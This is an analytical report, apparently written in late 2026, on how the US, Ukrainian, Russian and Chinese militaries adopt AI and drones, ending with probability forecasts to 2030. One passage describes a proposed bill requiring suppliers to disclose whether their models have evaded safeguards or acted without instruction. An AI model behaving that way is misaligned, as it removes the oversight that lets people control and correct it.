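Some of the barriers protect soldiers and civilians, and Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight without removing them. The Pentagon has mostly cut testing and oversight instead. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic weapons testing to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. He expected this to save $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered.

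The testing office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee in 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its remaining staff said that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that staff cuts had made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. Losing colleagues may have influenced their judgement, but GAO agreed that the office's capacity had fallen.

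In the worked example, a less accurate trial strengthened the case for committing early against a rival. A department that weakens its testers will therefore find the case for rushing more persuasive, even though the technology and the enemy haven't changed. Weaker testing may also slow adoption, because soldiers leave behind tools they don't trust, as Apache units did with the Shadow drone.

The Pentagon's oversight of AI is thin. Its "Responsible AI" programme, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were busy with a toolkit for generative AI, according to the October GAO report as summarised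 in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's roles and meetings and address the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

GAO's investigators also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said their project had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 that the department had reported by February. But the services and agencies carry out most of the safeguards, so their uncertainty matters more than unfilled posts at headquarters.

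In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would make the Pentagon collect more information from its largest AI suppliers. Companies with contracts worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who can access their models' inner workings and whether the models have evaded safeguards or acted without instruction. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour. The bill would narrow the gap between what suppliers and the Pentagon know about the models, but it would not address how officers use them, which the investigation of Minab may identify as the problem.

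The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, which made it harder to see who is responsible. An executive order of 29 September had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing, while defining the new term to cover the same technologies, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The office had reported to the deputy defense secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the research and engineering chief. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline it, but its deputy head, Andrew Mapes, says it sped up the work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

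The new name is not evidence of a new capability. The office also removed all but its two most senior officials from its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, and that an anonymous source said the colonel the Pentagon appointed to the job in August had already left it.

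### Why some uses spread faster than others

Frontier AI spread fastest where it fitted existing jobs. An officer who drafts a report with Gemini keeps the same commander and duties, and no unit has to disband. Giving out another login costs almost nothing, and mistakes in a draft are usually easy to fix.

Mistakes in targeting can have serious consequences, so the use of AI there needs a different explanation. Maven had nine years of development behind it, ready access to imagery, and a war that created demand. It also increased the number of targets found, which commanders already cared about. Rosen found that fighting forces get plenty of feedback on how well they perform accepted tasks but little on whether those are the right tasks. A staff that counts targets will value a tool that finds more of them. Steckler compares the number of targets struck in Iran with the sorties that Americans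 counted in Vietnam.

Autonomous weapons have spread slowly mainly for physical reasons. A small drone cannot carry the computer that the best software needs, and the United States cannot yet make cheap drones in large numbers. Progress in AI models will help much more with the computing problem than with the manufacturing one.

Doctrine and force structure have barely changed, and better models alone are unlikely to change them. Steckler expects the graduate-level requirements for the Army's new AI officers to produce too few of them, and an earlier Army scheme for AI specialists left its members with worse promotion outcomes than the Army at large. Rosen found that innovations stall under similar conditions. It is also hard to promote people in a profession that hasn't been defined, and GAO had advised the Pentagon to define which of its staff count as AI workers. The department planned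 to label those jobs by September 2026, but a year before that date it had reported no further progress.

The armed forces could reasonably describe their approach as hedging. They have bought software they can cancel and kept the units they may need, and some Army divisions are trying out drones in field training. Plummer recommends roughly this approach, and there are good reasons to take it with a technology that changes every few months. But hedging is useful only if the military learns from the delay. The Pentagon has cut its testers, and GAO found that the department's policies did not require it to collect lessons from its AI purchases. Both make it harder for the department to know when to reorganise.

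## How do China, Russia and Ukraine differ from the United States in adopting AI?

Ukraine and Russia have learned faster than the Pentagon which of their AI systems work, because they use them in battle every day. China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, and has to learn from exercises and other countries' wars.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), the defence analyst Ruzic compares three ways of buying military AI. Western governments try to remove risk before a system reaches the troops, which typically takes five to ten years. Russia sends weapons to the front early and corrects them there. Ruzic argues that sanctions pushed Russia towards cheap weapons and quick changes, and that these have worked better than the choices richer armies could afford. China, in Ruzic's account, uses state direction to combine advanced commercial technology with Russian speed. He treats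 Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that no state could reproduce in peace.

| | United States | Ukraine | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who buys** | The services, mostly through formal programmes | A central agency, individual units and charities | The defence ministry, with a central drone branch since late 2025 | The armed forces, from state companies and many private ones |
| **Who tests** | Mostly government testers, before troops get the system | Front-line units, often with engineers nearby | Front-line units, which report to manufacturers | Laboratories and exercises |
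| **How fast failures go** | The Apache–Shadow pairing lasted eleven years | Units can simply buy something else | Manufacturers modify weapons within weeks | Outsiders can't tell |
| **Freedom to improvise** | Little | Wide | Wide at first, now probably narrowing | Probably little |

### Ukraine shortens the queue

Before 2022, Ukraine's General Staff decided what the forces needed, and state enterprises took years to build it. In *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates how long each stage of acquisition took before and after Russia's full-scale invasion.

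| Stage | Before 2022 | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Approval for use | 1–2 years | Up to 3 months, but often 2 weeks for drones and electronic warfare |
| Contracting | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

Together, the stages once took nearly seven years at best, and they now take between about six months and two and a half years. Most of the time saved came from prototyping, because private companies adapted existing commercial products. Faster approval accounts for only a small part. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* that the country had seven drone manufacturers when the invasion began and now has more than 500.

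The two-week approval also covers only the last step of the old procedure and is valid only in wartime. Ukraine can accept this because a bad drone is a small loss, and a country fighting for survival loses far more by waiting.

In December 2024 the Ukrainian government began sending money for drones directly to military units, with $650 million for the following eleven months. By contrast, American combatant commands, the headquarters that run wars, control about 0.7 per cent of the US defence budget. Ukraine's defence ministry also awards units points for confirmed strikes and shares the highest scorers' methods, according to Resilience Media. The ministry planned to give more points for longer-range hits to encourage attacks on supplies and drone crews. Rosen found that fighting forces rarely change their measure of success in time. Ukraine can change its measure by adjusting the points,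 though units may still neglect useful work that earns none.

Foreign companies test their products on the same front line. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Skydio, an American company, built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed that enemies could do little to jam radio signals. Skydio had warned about this weakness, and Russian jamming did defeat the drone. Skydio's teams then visited Ukraine more than 30 times in two years while developing a model that could resist jamming.

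### Cheap guidance and human pilots

Ukraine's most common use of AI in weapons is limited to steering a small drone for the last stretch of its flight. A pilot flies the drone by video link, finds a target and flips a switch. A module about the size of a bar of soap then takes over, so jamming near the target matters much less. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes such modules for $50 to $100.

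Drawing on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so they would gain less. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the Fourth Law's founder cites a rise from 20 to 80 per cent in one brigade, but Bondar tells the newspaper that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones. A drone also counts as a hit if it lands near enough to its target, and a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

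Buying the module makes sense even if the claims are badly inflated. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. A $70 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate above about 17 per cent. At 75 per cent, each hit would cost $760.

In 2024 Ukraine ordered only 10,000 AI-assisted drones, out of about two million it built. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By July 2026 the technology had spread to fixed-wing drones that attack Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of these drones of one type, the Hornet, in three months, mostly with AI guidance, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions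 in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

Ukraine still trains many drone pilots. Matlack and Gill's *Teaching Humans in the Loop* puts the total so far in the tens of thousands, and Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* estimates that 25,000 to 40,000 fly in combat. The defence ministry counted just over 5,000 operators trained in 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine trained about 100 future pilots in 2025, defence ministry says* (2026), but that figure may leave out those trained at schools that units run themselves.

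A person has to bring the drone within sight of a target, recognise the target and decide to attack. Small drones carry weak computers and often cheap analogue cameras. Their software can tell a tank from a person, but it can't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Larger drones such as the Hornet carry equipment that can detect and track targets without a pilot, so this limit is easing first for them.

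Guidance also creates more work for pilots. Soldiers can learn to use it in under a day, so more people can fly drones, and the lower cost per hit makes more missions worthwhile. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, says drones already make 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This fits quite well with Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that easier prediction would raise the demand for human judgment.

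### Russia's Lancet

Ruzic bases much of his argument on the Lancet, a drone that can search for a target and then dive into it (a loitering munition). He writes that Russia had launched about 2,800 by mid-2024, at $30,000 to $35,000 each, and claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent.

His date is about six months too early. The figures come from a Russian media report of 12 January 2025, which Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery* passed on. Their origin is LostArmour, a website that Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* describes as pro-Russian. www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) gives the breakdown:

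| Result | Lancets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target destroyed | 738 | 26% |
| Target damaged | 1,444 | 51% |
| Result not observed | 417 | 15% |
| Remainder, presumably misses | 207 | 7% |
| **Total** | **2,806** | |

Some of the hits probably did little damage. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) notes several cases in which Lancets struck artillery without damaging it, and one officer had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times although it still worked.

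Ruzic wants armies to judge weapons by cost per effect. He compares a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, with a $30,000 munition that destroys one. But on the Russian figures, it took 3.8 Lancets to destroy a target. At $30,000 per Lancet, that is about $114,000 per target, which cuts the cheap weapon's advantage from ten times to less than three. This calculation understates the Lancet's value because it leaves out damaged targets, and putting a gun out of action for weeks is worth something. Even so, destroying a howitzer worth millions for $114,000 would still be a bargain.

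Ruzic also chose a successful case. Sanctions affected all Russian weapons, so a fair test of his theory would include those that got worse. He accepts that scarcity can weaken a force when it cuts off parts or talent.

The changes to the Lancet are better documented than how often it hits its targets. According to Ruzic, its manufacturer, ZALA, responds to operators' reports within weeks, and Kyiv Independent describes constant changes to its hardware and software. By early 2026 it had better antennas, more powerful warheads and improved video, but it still depended on smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computing modules.

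Many Russian drone units began as improvisations. Parfonov's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization* (2026) reports that Russia announced a separate branch for them in November 2025, with a central command that oversees development, procurement and training. About a year earlier, the Institute for the Study of War had warned in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* that centralising these units might slow their innovation. But a separate branch can offer drone officers the careers that Rosen thought lasting change required.

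Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in April 2026 that Russia's drone force had 101,000 people and would reach 165,500 by the end of the year (Balachuk, *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel*, 2026). Syrskyi has reasons to exaggerate, but IStories found similar figures in Russian defence ministry documents (*Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces*, 2026). Ukraine's drone commander complained that Russia was copying his organisation (Kyiv Independent, *Russia's expanding drone forces passes 100,000 personnel*, 2026). Both armies founded drone branches within four years of the invasion, much faster than the twenty to thirty years that Rosen advised peacetime planners to allow.

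### China writes, buys and waits

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare, which uses AI throughout sensing, command and weapons, as on the horizon. Chinese officers usually call it "intelligentized" warfare. One of its theorists, Wang Ronghui, developed the idea of "dissipative warfare" in articles of May 2023 and September 2025 in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Wang describes a continuous loop of sensing, deciding, acting and evaluating that would throw an enemy's military, political and economic systems into growing disorder. Ruzic interprets this as a plan to act while Western forces spend time on human review.

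The idea deserves attention, since Soviet officers understood precision strike before the Americans did. But the Soviet Union never managed to build what its officers described, and two newspaper articles can show what Chinese officers discuss but not what their units can do. Ruzic says he infers his Chinese model from outside indicators, and some of these are shaky. For example, he lists a March 2026 trial of autonomous boats among the exercises of 2024. He also says China has access to cutting-edge chip production, which American controls aim to deny it.

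The PLA's purchasing notices are better evidence. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. The PLA was mostly buying AI for intelligence analysis, maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in unmanned vehicles. The paper estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about a third of Bloomberg Government's American figure for the same year, though the two counts cover different things.

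The same centre's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) studied 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and institutes were the leading suppliers, but most organisations with more than one contract were newer firms that reported no state ownership. This supports Ruzic's claim that China draws heavily on its commercial sector. But the notices leave out secret purchases and cannot show whether units use what the PLA buys.

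The PLA's own press suggests that weak commanders are another obstacle. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in China, collected the army's self-criticism in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). One official slogan, the "five incapables", refers to some commanders' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Officers also complain of a "peace disease".

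Commanders like these are unlikely to experiment without orders, and they share authority with political officers. Chinese leaders may also find AI more attractive as a substitute for the judgment of commanders they don't trust. But the slogans are not a good reason to conclude that the PLA will adopt AI badly, because some of the criticism is routine exhortation and an army that publishes its failings is at least looking for them.

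### What onlookers learn

A state can learn from someone else's war how well a weapon works, without testing it itself. As in the worked example, an army that becomes surer of a weapon after watching Ukraine can justify committing early with less fear of its rival. Its rival has watched the same war and is also more likely to commit, which raises *q*. Both effects can speed up a race.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue that smaller wars probably speed up military AI competition, pointing to the exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Western companies also learn from Ukraine because it lets foreign partners train AI models on its battlefield data, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

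The argument's weaker step is the claim that faster competition raises the danger of war between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that this depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders. If onlookers conclude that cheap drones can stop an advancing army, they may rush to buy them and become less willing to attack anyone. The estimates also cover only the direction of each effect, not its size, so a "likely" increase in danger could be tiny.

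Observers can also draw the wrong lessons from a war, as many did from the Spanish Civil War. Ukraine and Russia are neighbours fighting on land along a slow-moving front, and most of their drones have short ranges. Planners can infer much less from this about a war over Taiwan, which lies about a hundred miles across the sea from mainland China.

### Can rivals copy?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become too complex to imitate easily. Before the First World War, Germany learned within years to build battleships that matched Britain's. China had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive espionage, because stolen designs do not include the experience of the engineers who made the parts work together.

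AI models look much easier to imitate, because developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that this makes chip export controls insufficient. He cites the Arena leaderboard, on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that one American official considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

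Distillation is cheap for a developer that already has a good model. Elbaum compares the $600 that Stanford researchers spent on a distilled model with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama. This is misleading, because the researchers started from the finished Llama and improved it with answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Many developers now have a good model to start from, because several companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The best of these are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American models.

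Gilli and Gilli's argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy still applies to the software, networks and trained people that a model depends on. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, adversaries can copy drone hardware within weeks, but encrypted software takes them longer. Maven needed nine years of work on imagery and networks, and officers who knew how to use it. A rival that downloads an equally good model would still have to build all of this, which is more like developing a stealth fighter than copying a file.

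The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have partly avoided the restrictions by using these chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Moonshot is among the companies the agencies accused of distillation, so copying evidently has not removed its need for chips.

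The controls matter much less for small drones. Ukraine's guidance modules cost about $70, and Russia has kept the Lancet supplied with smuggled parts. The shortage may therefore limit an army that wants thousands of AI agents in its headquarters but hardly affect one that wants cheap guided drones.

### Talking about human control

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, and their presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released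 after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the narrower and clearer principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Ukraine's drones show how loose Bessent's wording is. A pilot who picks out a lorry on a screen and lets software finish the attack is clearly involved in the decision. An officer who sends a drone to search a stretch of road and attack what it finds could claim to be involved too. Both governments could therefore build either weapon without breaking the promise. An agreement would restrain them more if it specified what a person must decide, such as whether to attack each target, although neither side could easily check the other's software.

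## How will defence bureaucracies integrate frontier AI by 2030, and how will that shape the race?

Agreeing to limit a weapon will be harder once armed forces rely on it. How soon that happens depends on how fast they adopt it, and the three best-known historical cases are a poor starting point for forecasting that speed.

### How long earlier technologies took

In the table, mass use means that a leading force fought a major campaign with the technology at the centre of its method.

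| Technology | First demonstration | Convincing demonstration | Mass use | Years from first | Years from convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 1917, HMS *Furious* | 1929, *Saratoga*'s mock raid on the Panama Canal | 1944, American carriers fighting in groups | 27 | 15 |
| Armour | 1917, Cambrai | 1939, Poland | 1940, France | 23 | 1 |
| Guided weapons | 1943, torpedoes and glide bombs | 1972, Thanh Hoa | 2003, Iraq | 60 | 31 |

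The answer depends heavily on where one starts counting. The end dates are no firmer, because a world war fixed two of them.

These technologies are also famous because they succeeded. The rail gun, the airborne laser and the Pentomic division never came into lasting use, so a list that included them would have no finite average adoption time. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, officials and contractors had promised for nearly twenty years that lasers and similar weapons would transform war, but the United States had still not fully deployed one.

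Three cases still allow a rough estimate. Project Maven began in 2017, so military AI will be about 13 years old in 2030, and none of the three technologies reached mass use within 13 years of its first demonstration. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough method for tiny samples, adds one imagined success and one imagined failure, which turns none in three into one in five. If the 2026 war with Iran counts as AI's convincing demonstration, 2030 is four years later. One of the three technologies reached mass use within four years of its convincing demonstration, so the rule gives two in five. The three cases therefore suggest a 20 to 40 per cent chance that AI will be central to how a leading force fights by 2030, though they leave out technologies that failed, which should lower the estimate.

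### Evidence for speed

The best outside evidence on the pace of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on the main benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The speed-up was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The 1.4 figure probably matters more to the Pentagon, which now buys mostly from Anthropic's competitors.

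Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. Mowshowitz also thinks recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI with less and less human help, could be less than a year away. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its existence is a weak reason to expect more acceleration than the public evidence shows.

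Past forecasts are another reason to expect rapid AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, predicted some of the slowest progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

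Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The main miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62 per cent and models scored 82.

Forecasts about AI's effects were more accurate than forecasts about its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. A military forecast concerns effects as much as abilities, so past underestimates of AI progress are only a partial reason to expect fast adoption.

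### Evidence for delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless they were redesigned. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

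METR's newer tests are evidence of that gap. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a military campaign is more like designing an evaluation than like doing mathematics.

Use of AI at work has also grown faster than its measured effects. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected. The extra use had no large effect on GDP or employment.

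These figures may understate what is coming, because companies have had the strongest AI agents for only a few months. Kapoor and colleagues identify what slows adoption but do not estimate how long the delay will last.

The two kinds of evidence are consistent if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose integrating a new system would take ten years, four for software and data and six for training, promotion, manufacturing and approval. If AI made the software and data work twice as fast, the total would fall to eight years. Making that work ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.4 years, and no further speedup could bring it below six.

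Ukraine's F-16s show how long it can take to put even a proven weapon into regular use during a war for survival. According to Steckler, the United States agreed to send them in May 2023, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine took several more months to fly them consistently, and there were crashes linked to pilot error during that time.

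### Forecasts for the American military

Each forecast below names an event that will either happen or not, because vaguer forecasts are hard to prove wrong.

The probabilities in this section's two tables are all inferred from the evidence above, and none comes directly from a source. They assume no war between great powers unless a forecast mentions one.

| Area | Forecast | Probability | What would settle it |
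|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | By the end of 2028, a million people in the Pentagon use frontier AI nearly every day | 75–90% | Pentagon usage figures |
| Savings | By the end of 2030, auditors confirm that AI has saved at least 1% of staff time | 15–30% | A report by GAO or the Pentagon's inspector general |
| Intelligence | By the end of 2028, Maven has its own budget line and uses frontier models in every regional command | 75–90% | Budget documents |
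| Cyber operations | By the end of 2028, the government confirms that AI agents carried out most steps of an attack on a foreign network | 50–70% | An official statement or declassified report |
| Targeting | By the end of 2030, a published rule sets a minimum human check for each target that AI suggests | 15–30% | The text of the rule |
| Autonomous weapons | By the end of 2030, American forces own 100,000 weapons that can find and attack targets without a pilot | 15–30% | Budget and inventory figures |
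| Doctrine | By the end of 2028, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have all published doctrine on AI agents | 75–90% | The manuals |
| Force structure | By the end of 2030, one service has reorganised at least a tenth of its combat units around AI or autonomous weapons | 10–20% | Published unit structures |
| Testing | By the end of 2028, the weapons-testing office again has at least 126 authorised civilian posts | 10–25% | Budget documents |

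**Office and intelligence work.** Regular use has grown at least sixfold since January 2025, to about half a million people, and needs only to double in about two years. The main threat to that growth is the shortage of computing power that the Pentagon's AI chief described. Savings are much less certain. Saving one per cent of staff time means saving the work of 30,000 people, and drafting every report to Congress with AI would save the work of about 140. To reach one per cent, auditors would have to find some two hundred uses that save as much. Maven should spread because Pentagon leaders have already ordered a formal program and no unit loses its job.

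Computing power and usable data may also be the best hedge, as the radio was in 1918. In War on the Rocks, Jensen and Hollenbeck point out that tanks, aircraft and artillery all turned out to need radios.

**Cyber operations.** Models improve fastest on tasks whose results can be checked, and an agent can tell at once whether it has broken into a network. Cyber operations also require no manufacturing, and in 2025 forecasters underestimated AI most on hacking. The chance that such an operation happens by 2028 is higher than the table suggests, perhaps 85 to 95 per cent, but governments rarely admit to attacks.

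**Targeting.** Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard Steckler calls loose by design. Leaders had to update the policy by September 2026, but leaders who complain of overbearing rules of engagement are unlikely to make it stricter. If the investigation of the Minab strike finds that the approving officer had only seconds to decide, the chance that the policy will require a minimum check might rise to about half.

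**Autonomous weapons.** Parts and trained units are bigger obstacles than money. At $30,000 each, about the price of a Russian Lancet, 100,000 weapons would cost $3 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that President Trump requested for defence in fiscal year 2027. Steckler thinks the Army may get many cheap drones that people fly and far fewer large ones that fly themselves. The Army's main course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while soldiers in Ukraine say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

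Ukraine or Russia will probably reach this scale first. Ukraine has recently been launching Hornet drones at a rate of about 40,000 a year. If the war continues, there is perhaps a 50 to 70 per cent chance that, in some year by 2030, one of the two will launch 100,000 drones that can find their own targets.

**Doctrine and force structure.** Militaries can easily publish a new manual without disbanding any units, but reorganising takes longer because officers need careers in the new units. If AI research is largely automated by the end of 2028, the chance of a large reorganisation by 2030 might be 30 per cent, since even with much stronger models it would still depend on the same promotion boards and training schools. Otherwise it might be 10 per cent. Assuming a one-in-four chance of that automation, the overall chance is 15 per cent. This is below the 20 to 40 per cent from the historical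 cases because those cases leave out the failures.

**Testing.** The present administration cut the testing posts, and its term lasts until January 2029. The chance of restoring them should rise considerably after that, because it would cost little and GAO has documented the damage from the cuts. A weapon that failed in soldiers' hands could bring the posts back sooner. In Vietnam, the Pentagon rushed the M-16 rifle to marines, who found that it often failed.

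### Forecasts for the race

| Question | Forecast | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do announcements outrun capability? | By the end of 2029, the US Army has received fewer than two million drones | 80–90% | Delivery figures |
| Does a failure change the pace? | By the end of 2030, the US military stops using an AI system for at least a month after a deadly error | 35–50% | Official notices or court records |
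| Does a war change the pace? | If American and Chinese forces fight for three months or more before 2029, a US service reorganises a tenth of its combat units by the end of 2030 | 45–65% | Published unit structures |
| Do companies slow down together? | By the end of 2028, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all delayed training new models for at least three months at the same time | 5–15% | Company statements |
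| Do states agree on limits? | By the end of 2030, the United States and China have published a joint statement on human control of AI weapons | 45–60% | The statement |
| Do the limits have substance? | By the end of 2030, they have signed a text that names decisions, other than nuclear use, that people must make | 10–20% | The text |

#### Announcements and capability

The Army recently launched SkyFoundry, a partnership with industry that aims to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years. The Pentagon's Replicator program aimed for several thousand drones but delivered hundreds by its deadline. A Ukrainian manufacturer won the first phase of the Pentagon's latest drone competition, well ahead of the American entrants. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese parts.

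Spending may also look like an arms race. The request for 2027 is about 50 per cent higher than the 2026 budget of about $1 trillion. If Congress granted a third of that increase, spending would rise by about 17 per cent, or about 13 per cent after inflation of 3 per cent, which is above Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent. Yet the $4.2 billion requested for AI infrastructure is only about 0.3 per cent of the 2027 request. Chinese planners who see the budget and the "AI first" slogans could easily overestimate what American units can do with AI, much as Khrushchev's boasts led Washington to overestimate Soviet missile strength. In the worked example, such an overestimate would raise *q*, the chance the planners assign to an American commitment.

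The lead in AI models matters less to the military AI race than the American or Chinese government tends to assume. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's portal nearly seven months after OpenAI announced that it would be added. Much of the American lead can disappear before military staff get access to a model, and a Chinese force with faster approvals could be using a comparable one at about the same time. If so, the advantage by 2030 should go to whichever force is better at testing, training and production.

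#### Failures and wars

Two cases suggest, though they can't establish, that armed forces stop using a system more readily when they doubt that it works than when it works but strikes the wrong place. After a series of accidents in 2020, the Navy grounded its Fire Scout drones for months, and in 2024 it decided to give them up. The Minab strike killed far more people but has not visibly slowed Maven. Even a suspension would probably affect one system rather than the whole effort, and there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that a single failure would reduce total American spending on military AI the following year.

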